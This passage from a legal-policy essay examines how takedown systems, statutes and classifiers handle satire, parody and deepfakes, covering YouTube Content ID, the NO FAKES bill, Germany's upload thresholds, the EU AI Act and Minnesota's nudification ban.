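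An uploader can dispute the claim, and the dispute goes to the rightsholder who made it. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the rightsholder has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask for the video's removal. If the rightsholder does nothing, the claim expires. An uploader who loses the dispute can appeal, and a rightsholder who still objects must then send a formal notice under section 512. That notice puts a copyright strike on the uploader's account, and three strikes can end the channel. The uploader can send a counter-notice only after the formal notice.

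Few disputes get that far. Uploaders filed 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021, and only 38,864 of them, about one in 95, led to a formal notice at the end of the appeals, according to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*. Rightsholders sued in fewer than 1% of counter-notice cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Even if every formal notice had drawn a counter-notice, that rate would imply fewer than 400 lawsuits, or less than one for every 9,000 disputes.

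### What the success rate measures

Rightsholders gave way to uploaders in 60% of Content ID disputes in early 2021 and in more than 65% in 2024. These figures cover only disputed claims, so they don't show that most Content ID claims are wrong.

The share of disputes that YouTube uploaders win is not a reliable estimate of the share of all copyright claims that are wrong, because uploaders choose which claims to dispute. In 2024 they disputed only 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of claims that people made by hand. Those who objected probably had better cases than those who had simply put a hit song behind a holiday video.

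Some users with good cases also never file a dispute, out of fear or ignorance, so the figures omit them. YouTube has pointed to the low number of disputes, particularly over automated matches. EFF replied that this "rings hollow" to users, who have no time or money to lobby for better treatment and nowhere comparable to take their videos. Both may be partly right, and the success rate of the disputes that other users do file can't resolve the disagreement.

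An uploader's win does not always mean that the claim was wrong. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders typically win because the rightsholder drops the claim or fails to answer in time. A record company, for example, may decide that a video with 300 views is not worth a reply. Plagiarism Today doubts that a month's wait counts as a result in the uploader's favour. Winning after a month is of little use if the video is a joke about that week's news.

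Many disputes also have nothing to do with fair use. YouTube's first transparency report warned that registered files with flawed or conflicting ownership data cause problems. Two companies may claim the same recording, or a pianist may receive a claim for playing a Bach prelude that is in the public domain. Other uploaders have a licence that the system does not know about. The published success rate combines these disputes with disputes about parody, so it does not measure how well rightsholders judge parodies. Better ownership records would fix some of the errors without anyone having to interpret the law.

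### Likeness claims on YouTube

YouTube has built a similar system for faces. It scans AI-generated videos for people who have enrolled and shows them the matches. YouTube announced a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, so a serving mayor might now be able to use it.

A match has fewer automatic consequences than in Content ID. The enrolled person reviews the video and may ask for its removal, but YouTube says that detection does not guarantee removal and that it protects satire of powerful people. Its help page lists parody and satire among the factors the company considers when assessing a request. YouTube therefore makes a judgment itself that it leaves to rightsholders in the first round of a copyright dispute. It may have little choice, because politicians can hardly judge videos that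 mock them neutrally.

In August 2026 YouTube added four dispute categories for creators who think a likeness claim is mistaken. One is for people with documented consent. Another, "Parody, Satire, or Public Interest", covers transformative uses for comedy, criticism or news, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. Creators can also see who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. These may be different people, since a representative can file for the person in the video.

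YouTube's new category treats parody and satire alike, although *Campbell* gives satirists a weaker claim to fair use. This makes sense for faces, because someone who ridicules a mayor has little choice but to show the mayor. The category's use of the legal term "transformative" is more troublesome. California's courts have applied that term to likenesses by asking how much the artist added, and it is unclear from Social Media Today's account of the category whether an exact copy of a face can qualify if only the setting is absurd.

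With the new category, creators have a place to make their argument, and reviewers know which argument to check. But anyone can tick the box, including people who post deceptive fakes, so someone still has to watch the video.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

Congress took a stricter approach to sexual images. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz told the Senate about a high school student who had used AI to "nudify" a classmate's picture and sent the result around the school. The girl's parents reported the images to the social media company in vain, according to his speech in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024). Cruz wanted to pass his Take It Down Act without a formal vote, but Senator Cory Booker objected, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* records. Congress passed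 the bill the following year, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real pictures. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that don't comply.

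The person sends a signed request that locates the image and states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. Unlike section 512, the Act has no counter-notice process for the uploader and no special penalty for false requests. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

This procedure works well for the captioned nude. The politician can truthfully state that nobody obtained consent, and the caption "satire" does not affect the platform's duty. A reviewer has to recognise a naked body and a convincing likeness, which is far easier than deciding what a song comments on. Delay does harm because people can copy the image and the humiliation starts with the first few viewers. Because these pictures are so alike, a fixed deadline will produce relatively few mistakes when requests are honest.

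Critics of the Take It Down Act, including EFF, have focused on invalid removal requests. A platform with two days to act and nothing to lose by removing an image may not check whether it is actually intimate or a convincing fake. A politician could report an unflattering cartoon. Trump added to this worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online.

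That July, an episode of *South Park* ended with a realistic video of a naked Trump in a desert. It was plainly satire, and its talking genitals would have made it hard to mistake for a recording. A reviewer who watched the whole scene would probably decide that the Act didn't cover it, but one who saw only a still frame of the face and body might decide otherwise. The Act's definition depends on how a reasonable person would see the depiction "as a whole", but a 48-hour deadline and a long queue encourage reviewers to look at only part of it.

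It is difficult to know how often any of this happens, because the Act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive or report how many they later judged mistaken. Urban and colleagues could study copyright errors because Google had sent copies of the notices it received to a public archive. Intimate images need more privacy, but platforms could still publish totals or let researchers check a confidential sample. Without such data, the claims that the Act removes only abuse and that it suppresses satire both remain untested.

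### The NO FAKES Act

S. 4591 would extend removal procedures to all realistic digital replicas. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the bill with a dozen colleagues in May 2026. The Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The details below come from the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that Coons and Blackburn drafted for the committee.

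The bill would give every person a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Ordinary caricature would usually fall outside this definition because it is not realistic. The right could last up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept using and renewing it.

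Several uses would be lawful without permission:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant;
- documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody that is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest";
- fleeting or negligible uses.

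None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas. The captioned nude would therefore have no satire defence under this bill either.

The third exclusion is broad, because it protects satire as well as parody and applies even if the creator could have used someone else's face. But its qualifying words leave room for arguments about a work's merit, which is not part of the test for parody under *Campbell*. A mayor's lawyer could argue that a cruel video is not "bona fide" satire, or that it does not serve the public interest.

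The procedure resembles section 512, with some important differences.

| | Section 512 (copyright) | NO FAKES bill (faces and voices) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the complainant consider exceptions? | Yes, under *Lenz* | Yes, under the bill's own wording |
| Later uploads of the same file | The platform need not look for them | Platforms built around user uploads must remove exact matches |
| Signature on a counter-notice | Electronic is enough | By hand, in front of a notary |
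| Restoration | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues | After at least 14 days if the platform chooses, unless the complainant sues |
| Knowingly false complaint or counter-notice | Actual damages and legal costs | $25,000, or actual damages and legal costs if these are higher |

The bill improves on *Lenz* in its handling of false complaints. The complainant must state a good-faith belief that none of the speech exclusions applies. The bill treats anyone who fails to consider the exclusions in good faith as having knowingly lied, and that person owes at least $25,000. Lenz spent years arguing about the value of a video that had been offline for a few weeks, so a fixed minimum would make such cases far more worthwhile to bring.

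The same penalty applies to the person who replies. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes this as policing the channel "at both ends". Applying the same penalty to both sides is less fair than it looks, because a record company can train its staff to consider satire, whereas a teenager who posts one video might not know what the exclusions mean. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, by the adult industry trade group Free Speech Coalition, notes that the notary requirement is stricter than the DMCA's requirement of an electronic signature.

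Restoration is the weakest part of the bill's procedure. Holland & Knight (2026) summarises the procedure as returning content if nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill's steps apply only if the platform "opts" to put the material back. A platform could ignore a valid counter-notice and keep its protection against claims by the person depicted, whereas under section 512 it would lose its protection against claims by the uploader.

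### The villain mayor under the bill

Suppose that ten days before an election, a user posts the video of the mayor freezing the river. The mayor's campaign discusses the satire exclusion, convinces itself that the video is merely abusive, and sends a notice. That would probably satisfy the duty to consider the exclusion in good faith, even if a judge would disagree.

If the platform removes the video, it owes the mayor nothing. If it leaves the video up and a court later finds that the exclusion did not apply, it owes at least $25,000, even if it otherwise made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure. If its lawyers are 95% sure that the video is protected, the expected payment is still 5% of $25,000, or $1,250, before legal fees. If they are 99.9% sure, it is $25, which may be more than the video earns in advertising. A court that thought the platform had not made a good-faith effort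 could award up to $750,000 for the video.

Under the bill, a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. This limit does not cover a platform that knows the video is a replica and reasonably believes it is satire. The villain mayor video is the second kind of case, since the face is convincing and nobody disputes that a machine made it.

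So the platform removes the video. It must also take down later uploads of the same file, including one that a journalist posts to ask whether the removal was right. The bill permits news coverage, but a digital fingerprint (a code computed from the file) is the same regardless of who posts the file or what they write beneath it.

Once notified, the creator signs a statement before a notary that the video is satire, with a short explanation. An AI label would not be a defence, so the explanation has to rest on the content: the ray gun, the frozen river and the mayor's record in office. The creator also gives an address and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. A creator who wants to stay anonymous may be unable to, because the person depicted can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader.

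If the platform chooses to restore the video, it must wait at least 14 days, and by then the election is over. If the mayor sues, the video stays down while the case continues. The creator would probably win, because the scene is impossible and mocks a public official. Even then, the creator would recover legal fees only if the mayor had sued in bad faith, while a winning mayor would always recover them. The creator could also face claims under state election law, because the U.S. Senate text introduced in May leaves state statutes on election-related replicas in force.

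### The arguments in the Senate

The sponsors' argument that people need a remedy they can afford is a good answer to much of this. Someone whose voice a scammer has cloned to ask relatives for money cannot wait for a trial any more than Lenz could. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the American record industry's trade group, stresses that the bill protects everyone, not only celebrities. It also says that the bill expressly protects news and satire, and that platforms can avoid lawsuits by removing fakes promptly. The sponsors also responded to earlier criticism. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* presents the counter-notice as an addition to protect free speech.

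Blackburn tried to pass the bill on 30 September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, he asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI videos that Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called the bill, which had been through hearings, technical advice and committee votes, "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

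Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, and he offered to keep working with Blackburn. His own Take It Down Act also makes platforms remove material before any court has judged it, and gives uploaders fewer ways to object. The two positions are compatible, though, because satire often needs the recognisable likenesses of politicians that the bill covers and seldom needs the realistic nudes covered by his act.

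Cruz's worry about satire is only partly justified. The bill's text excludes satire broadly enough that *The Onion* should win in court, but its videos could be taken down without a court ever seeing them. Congress could reduce that risk without weakening the bill against scams. It could allow electronic signatures, require platforms to restore material when nobody sues, and give a platform that reasonably believes a video is satire the same relief as one that reasonably believes it is not a replica. None of these changes would help a satirist in the last ten days of an election campaign unless Congress also shortened the 14-day wait.

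## Replacing the balancing with thresholds, presumptions and labels

American takedown procedures set deadlines for removing material, but someone still has to decide whether a video is satire. Lawmakers can replace part of that decision with a fact that software can check, such as the length of a clip or whether the uploader has ticked a box. German copyright law does this for short borrowings, and the EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes. In 2026 Minnesota banned a category of AI tool without a defence for parody. Rules like these save effort when cases are alike, as Kaplow's model shows, but they go wrong on cases that differ from the rest.

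### The two duties in Article 17

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive covers commercial services that store and promote large amounts of material uploaded by users. Waiblinger and Pukas (2022), in *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law*, give YouTube and Vimeo as examples of platforms that are now responsible under copyright law for their users' uploads. A platform that has no licence for a work can avoid liability only if it does the following:

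- makes its best efforts to obtain a licence;
- makes its best efforts to keep out specific works that rightsholders have identified to it;
- removes a work quickly after a well-supported notice, and makes its best efforts to stop people uploading it again.

Although the directive does not mention filters, a platform can hardly keep out a song without checking what people upload. SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government's action against Article 17* (2022), a note from a society for technology lawyers, describes the exemption as requiring active monitoring.

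Article 17 also requires that efforts by platforms and rightsholders to prevent infringement not make lawful uploads unavailable, including parody and pastiche. Preventing infringement while keeping lawful uploads available is hard because a matching system detects borrowing, which parodies and unlawful copies have in common.

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the parts of Article 17 that require platforms to prevent uploads. It argued that platforms would have to filter everything before publication and that users had too little protection against mistakes. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court accepted much of the first argument, agreeing that large platforms had no practical alternative to automatic filtering and that filtering restricts freedom of expression. Rosati and Lipski explain in *The CJEU judgment in the “Polish challenge”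 case (C-401/19)* that the court still dismissed the case because it found the safeguards in Article 17 appropriate.

The judges reconciled the two duties by relying on a difference in the directive's wording. Platforms need only make their best efforts to prevent infringement, but they must actually keep lawful uploads available. A platform therefore cannot excuse blocking a parody by showing that it tried hard to stop piracy. Using a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Platforms would usually have to make that assessment for a song with mocking new words, but rarely for an unaltered copy of a complete film.

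That left the member states to write procedures that platforms could follow. In June 2021 the European Commission had issued guidance that would generally limit automatic blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads. It also let rightsholders earmark works, such as a new film, whose unauthorised release could cause serious economic harm, so that platforms would take more care over them. The CJEU's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, objected that a platform should not block an upload merely because a rightsholder claims it could cause such harm.

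### Fifteen seconds, 160 characters and 125 kilobytes

Germany's implementing act (UrhDaG) has applied since 1 August 2021, according to the federal government's *Act to adapt copyright law*. The bill in the German government's *Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Sharing Content Service Providers* (2021) has separate parts for authorised, unauthorised and presumably authorised uses.

The presumption matters when a matching system finds a work that its owner wants blocked. The platform must leave the upload online for the time being if it meets these conditions:

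1. It contains less than half of the other person's work. Pictures are an exception, and users may include them whole.
2. It combines the borrowed part with other content.
3. The borrowing is minor, or the uploader has flagged it as legally permitted.

A borrowing counts as minor if it uses no more than 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of a picture, and is non-commercial or earns only insignificant income. An earlier draft from the justice ministry allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes. Nothing about parody explains why the limits were lowered. They are political compromises, and they are useful because a program can check them.

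For longer borrowings, the platform must, before blocking, tell the uploader that a rightsholder wants the material blocked, explain that the use needs a legal exception, and offer the flag. If the match comes only after the upload is online, the upload stays up for 48 hours even without a flag, to give the uploader time to respond. Someone who repeatedly flags uploads wrongly temporarily loses access to the flag.

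The platform informs the rightsholder, who can then complain. Impartial people, not software, must decide the complaint within a week, after hearing both sides. The upload stays online during that week unless a trusted rightsholder has one of its employees check it and then states that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the material up would seriously damage the work's commercial use. The platform must then block the upload immediately until it has decided the complaint.

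The thresholds therefore determine only what happens to an upload until a person has looked at it, and that person still applies the ordinary exceptions. A 12-second clip can turn out to infringe, and a two-minute clip can be a lawful parody. The American classroom guidelines of 1976 similarly leave open whether longer copying is lawful. The main difference from section 512 is that under the German act the rightsholder usually waits up to a week for a video to come down, while an American parodist who sends a counter-notice waits for it to go back up.

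Platforms also owe authors appropriate remuneration for presumed uses, and for caricatures, parodies and pastiches that are in fact lawful. Collecting societies claim the money, and the user pays nothing. In the United States, a songwriter has no right to payment for a fair parody. The German payment reduces the author's loss from a wrong presumption, because the author receives something even if nobody complains. A small payment would not have met the objection of the heirs in *Deckmyn*, who did not want their comic book associated with a racist message.

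### The mocking song in Germany

The user's song sets new words to a famous melody, and we suppose it lasts three minutes. If YouTube's system fails to recognise the melody because the recording is new, the song stays online and the German thresholds are never applied. For the table, we assume that the system recognises the melody and that the rightsholder has asked for blocking.

| Version of the song | Does the act presume it lawful? |
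|---|---|
| 12 seconds of the melody in a longer comic video, no income | Yes, without a flag |
| The same clip with substantial advertising income | Only if the user flags it |
| 40 seconds of the melody with new words | Only if the user flags it |
| The whole melody with new words | No, even if the user flags it |

The last row is the most important for musicians. Setting new words to a complete tune is one of the oldest ways to make a song parody, and it fails the first condition because it uses more than half of the work. Changing all the lyrics does not help because German law treats a song's words and music as separate works. The platform may therefore block the parody automatically, although *Deckmyn* sets no limit on how much a parody can borrow. The user can complain and may well win, but the parody stays offline while the complaint is pending.

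A cautious user could post 85 seconds of the melody, flag it and benefit from the presumption. This is an advantage over fair use, which gives users no number to aim for. But people will also shorten jokes to fit the limit, including some that depend on the last verse.

None of the rows depends on what the new words mock, so the act treats the 12-second clip the same way whether they ridicule the song, the mayor or nothing. A parent who puts 12 seconds of the original recording under a holiday video also gets the presumption, even though the video does not respond to the song and is neither a parody nor a pastiche. The threshold therefore allows an unlawful use, at least until somebody complains.

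Volume makes the problem worse, because someone could split a three-minute song into twelve 15-second clips and upload each one separately with different footage. Each clip could pass the test, and a rightsholder might need twelve complaints to remove them all. The picture limit is even easier to meet, because it is set in kilobytes, and file size is a poor measure of how much of the picture is shown. An uploader can turn a photograph that is over the limit into a minor use by saving it at a lower quality.

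Only data can show how often the presumption protects parodies and how often it protects holiday videos. The act does not require platforms to publish how many uploads people flag, how many of those draw complaints, or who wins, but it does entitle researchers to ask platforms how they detect and block content. The directive schedules a Commission review for no earlier than 7 June 2026, which would be a good time to collect these figures.

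A count of complaints alone would mislead the Commission, just as Content ID's dispute rate is a poor measure of its errors. A better study would take a random sample of uploads that matched a registered work, including those whose uploaders gave up when they saw a copyright warning. Lawyers would then assess each upload without knowing what the platform did.

### Labels for deepfakes

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses deception by requiring whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear to be authentic. The duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a campaign's advertising agency has to label its deepfakes, but someone who makes one for friends does not.

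The Act imposes a lighter duty on work that is "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker must still disclose that it contains artificial content, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For a satirical film, a line in the credits might be enough. This is much gentler than California's satire label. The European label also describes how the video was made, without forcing a comedian to announce that it is a joke.

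Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaking it can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing several parts of the AI Act. The delay it proposed within Article 50 was for a separate duty, which requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output.

A program can check whether a label is present, but applying Article 50(4) also takes judgment about whether the content would falsely appear authentic and whether it is evidently satirical. The villain mayor video is an easy case. Nobody would mistake the frozen river for a real event, so the video may not be a deepfake at all, and if it is, it is plainly satire. But suppose a professional comedian makes a video in which the mayor gives a slightly too honest answer at a press conference. The satire is not evident, so the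 comedian must make the full disclosure, which is also likely to damage this joke the most.

The lighter duty therefore helps the satirists whom a label would harm least. However, mistakes do relatively little harm, because a video that a regulator wrongly classifies gets a more prominent label and the public can still watch it, whereas a mistake about satire under the takedown procedures removes the work.

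Labels can replace judgment only when the sole harm is that people believe something false. Labeling the mocking song as AI-generated doesn't affect whether the user may borrow the melody, and a label wouldn't make the captioned nude any less humiliating.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Legislators can ban that kind of picture whatever its purpose. Minnesota came close with a law known as HF 1606, which 197 legislators voted for and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The law regulates the services that make the pictures and does not penalise users who post them.

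The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other service from nudifying a picture or letting a user do so. To nudify means to create or alter a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only results so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. A victim can claim up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

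HF 1606 has no exception for parody, news or even consent. According to the summary for legislators in *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the only exemption is for software that requires substantial technological or artistic skill from a human creator.

The evidence before the legislature explains why it chose to regulate the tools. Three women told a committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and of dozens of others. One of them, Molly Kelly, said that a 12-year-old could do the same to a classmate in the time it takes to walk between lessons. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts this testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues that preventing such images from being made is better than relying on removal laws such as the Take It Down Act, which come too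 late. Somebody first has to find the image, and more than half of victims do not know who made it.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that Minnesota had a legitimate interest in preventing fake nudes of real people, but argued that the law also bans a great deal of harmless and political material. News From The States reports one of its examples, an AI picture posted by Donald Trump that shows him, the vice president and several cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. Another shows the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo.

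These examples depend on what counts as an intimate part. Reason magazine notes that the definition includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", which might cover a man's bare chest, and that a service could break the law by letting people generate bikini pictures of themselves. The state replied that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one with a camera. This reply deals reasonably well with nude selfies, but it doesn't help someone who wants an AI picture of themselves on a beach they have never visited.

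### Whether realistic satire is exempt

The state claims in its brief that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire", relying on the realism requirement and on *Hustler v. Falwell*. It argues that a picture is not parody if a reasonable person would believe that the body in it belongs to the politician, because parody is by definition something that people cannot reasonably take as fact.

This works for a crude cartoon, but realistic pictures can be satire too. Viewers may know from an absurd setting that a scene never happened and still think the body looks like the politician's own, and the definition depends only on what they would believe about the body. The brief also undermines its own claim when it discusses xAI's example of a politician as a shirtless strongman. According to the brief, that picture would be acceptable if the satirist made it without automatic tools, such as in Photoshop.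 If satire were fully exempt, the choice of software would not matter. It is more accurate to say that HF 1606 exempts unrealistic satire, as well as realistic satire by people with the skill to make it without automatic tools.

The skill exemption separates pictures by the effort they take, which is a poor guide to the harm they do. An expert with Photoshop can make a nude as convincing and cruel as one from Grok. But exempt pictures are harder to produce in volume, because few people have the skill and each picture takes them time. The exemption also favours professionals. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) suggested that the ban might cover the *South Park* scene of a naked Trump. Professional artists who closely directed the software could claim the exemption, but a fan who typed a request for a similar scene could not.

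Techdirt also compares HF 1606 with an older Minnesota law against distributing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it was narrow and had clear exemptions. The comparison suggests that the legislature could repair the new law by adding a consent exception and limiting the definition to nudity. The law would still stop the abuse the three women described, but it would not cover most of xAI's examples.

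In response to the constitutional challenge, the state mainly argues that HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, not speech. If the courts agree, the law will have to pass a less demanding test. But the ban applies only when a tool produces a particular kind of picture, so xAI has a good argument that the law is based on content.

### The September ruling and the appeal

Federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September 2026. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, and that xAI's wait of nearly three months suggested it was in no urgent danger. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later in the case (MPR News, 2026). The US Justice Department had already filed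 in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

xAI appealed the same day, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) points out. In February the same court had refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law for a challenger who had waited 16 months. The judges may have treated xAI differently because it waited less, or because they thought its arguments stronger, and nobody outside the court can tell which.

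In early November, while the appeal was still pending, Kosseff (2026) argued in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. HF 1606 imposes strict liability, so a company can break the law even if it forbids nudification and tries hard to prevent it. Suppose a company's service makes a million pictures for people in Minnesota and its filter misses one prohibited picture in every 100,000. Those ten pictures could cost the company up to $5 million. It can reduce the risk by refusing every request that involves bare skin, and it owes nothing for the lawful pictures it refuses to make.

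### The captioned nude under the ban

The captioned nude is close to a typical example of what HF 1606 prohibits, because it is a realistic, AI-generated picture of a real politician naked. The "satire" caption makes no difference, because the service breaks the law when it produces the picture, before anyone adds the caption. The politician could sue the service but would need a different law to sue the person who posted the picture. If that person had made it skilfully in Photoshop, HF 1606 would not apply to anyone. The state cannot enforce the law against xAI while the Eighth Circuit's order stands.

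Banning pictures like this one leads to few mistakes. A satirist can have a serious reason to show a politician naked. For example, a satire based on the emperor's new clothes depends on nakedness. But a drawing can usually make the same point, and a photorealistic version adds mostly humiliation.

The case for the ban weakens as it covers more kinds of pictures. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 of every 1,000 realistic AI nudes of real people are abusive. Banning them prevents 990 harmful pictures and 10 lawful ones. Now suppose the ban also covers 1,000 pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear, of which 200 are abusive. This extension prevents another 200 harmful pictures and 800 lawful ones. A legislature might accept the first tradeoff and reject the second, but HF 1606, read broadly, bans both groups of pictures.

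Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. When the German presumption protects an infringing clip, the clip is online, the rightsholder is notified, and a human can correct the error within a week. When a German platform wrongly blocks a full-length parody, the user still has a recording and can complain, but when a tool refuses a lawful request, there is nothing to restore. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had changed in the state before Frank ruled, and no transparency report counts the jokes that people could no longer make. Minnesota could estimate how many there were by requiring AI companies to keep a random sample of refused requests, with the names removed, for researchers to examine.

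## How accurately classifiers can recognise fair use and parody

Software can apply Germany's 15-second limit, but the limit doesn't help a user who sings mocking words to an entire melody. To keep such a parody online without waiting for a complaint, a platform would need a classifier that can distinguish it from an unlawful copy. Most copyright software on the large platforms only detects copying, and scholars disagree about whether it could ever do more.

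### What a match shows

A matching system compares the digital fingerprint of each upload with those of registered works. *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* (Yu, 2020) quotes Sag's explanation that changing one word of a text completely changes the simplest kind of fingerprint. Content ID is more tolerant and can match incomplete or poor-quality copies.

A match is good evidence that an upload contains part of another work, but a court needs to know much more, as the table shows.

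| Legal question | What a match contributes | What else a judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use (US) | Nothing | What the new work comments on, and whether it earns money |
| Nature of the original (US) | The title, which a database can link to a type of work | Very little |
| Amount taken (US) | The length of the overlap | How important that part was, and how much the purpose required |
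| Market effect (US) | A hint, if the copy is nearly complete | What the owner sells or licenses, and what would happen if many people did the same |
| Parody (EU) | Evidence that the upload evokes the original | Whether it is noticeably different and humorous, and where the fair balance lies |
| Pastiche (EU) | Evidence of shared elements | Whether people can recognise an artistic dialogue |

The amount taken is the factor software can assess best, but measuring it does not settle whether the use was fair. Twenty seconds of a famous chorus may be too much for a sincere cover version and reasonable for a parody, so a judge has to know the purpose before deciding whether the amount was fair. Yu quotes another scholar, Nicolas Suzor, who similarly says that Content ID cannot distinguish a person who copies a few minutes of a sports match to make fun of it from one who shares them in a way that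 could cost the broadcaster money.

### Facts outside the file

A classifier that analysed the lyrics of the mocking song would have more evidence, but some of the relevant facts are not in the recording. The user may have a licence, or the songwriter may already sell comic versions. Whether listeners will understand a joke about the mayor can depend on what the mayor did last week. In the clip of JD Vance discussed earlier, the decisive evidence was the next sentence of his speech, which the person who posted the clip had cut.

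Elkin-Koren suggests that software could use substitutes for some of these facts. A web address ending in .edu points to educational use, and advertisements point to commercial use. The uploader could also choose a label such as "personal" or "educational". She suggests treating commercial use as a rough indicator of market effect. Yu suggests using audience data to find the "heart" of a work, since Amazon records which passages Kindle readers highlight most and Netflix records which scenes viewers replay.

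These substitutes are easy to compute, but they can mislead. Elkin-Koren describes a 24-minute lecture on music copyright by the Harvard law professor William Fisher, which came down after a claim by Sony Music. It contained about 45 seconds of a song and 15 seconds of a cover version. A program looking for .edu addresses would not have recognised the lecture as educational if Fisher had posted it on an ordinary video site. Treating commercial use as a sign of market harm also comes close to the presumption against commercial copying that the Supreme Court rejected in *Campbell*. Reader highlights can mislead because a parodist is allowed to borrow the most memorable part of a work. A program would have to know that an upload was a parody before it could tell whether borrowing a popular passage should count against the upload.

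### Burk's objections

Burk (2019) concluded in *Algorithmic Fair Use* that software cannot apply fair use. He accepted that engineers could program some narrower exceptions. American law lets nonprofit agricultural organisations perform music at their fairs, for example, and a program might check the location of a performance against a calendar of events. It is much harder to write code that predicts how a parody will affect the market for the original song.

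Machine learning avoids some of this difficulty, because engineers can train a system on past cases without defining fair use themselves. But Burk argues that such a system only detects numerical patterns that correlated with findings of fair use in its training data. People must still decide whether a pattern means anything, and he cites the well-known correlation between the American stock market and butter production in Bangladesh as an example of one that doesn't. A fair use classifier could make a subtler mistake of this kind by learning the pattern Sag found, that defendants do better against individual owners, although an owner's being an individual is no reason to call a parody fair.

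Someone also has to choose the data, the model of the market and the weight of each factor. Even fixed rules leave room for such choices. Yu mentions an experiment in which three teams of programmers turned part of New York's traffic law into code, and their programs gave different results on real driving data. Burk expects copyright owners and platforms to make these choices for fair use, because they have the money and the motive to build the systems. He also worries that a classifier would preserve the law as it stood when engineers trained it, and that every update would introduce changes of its own.

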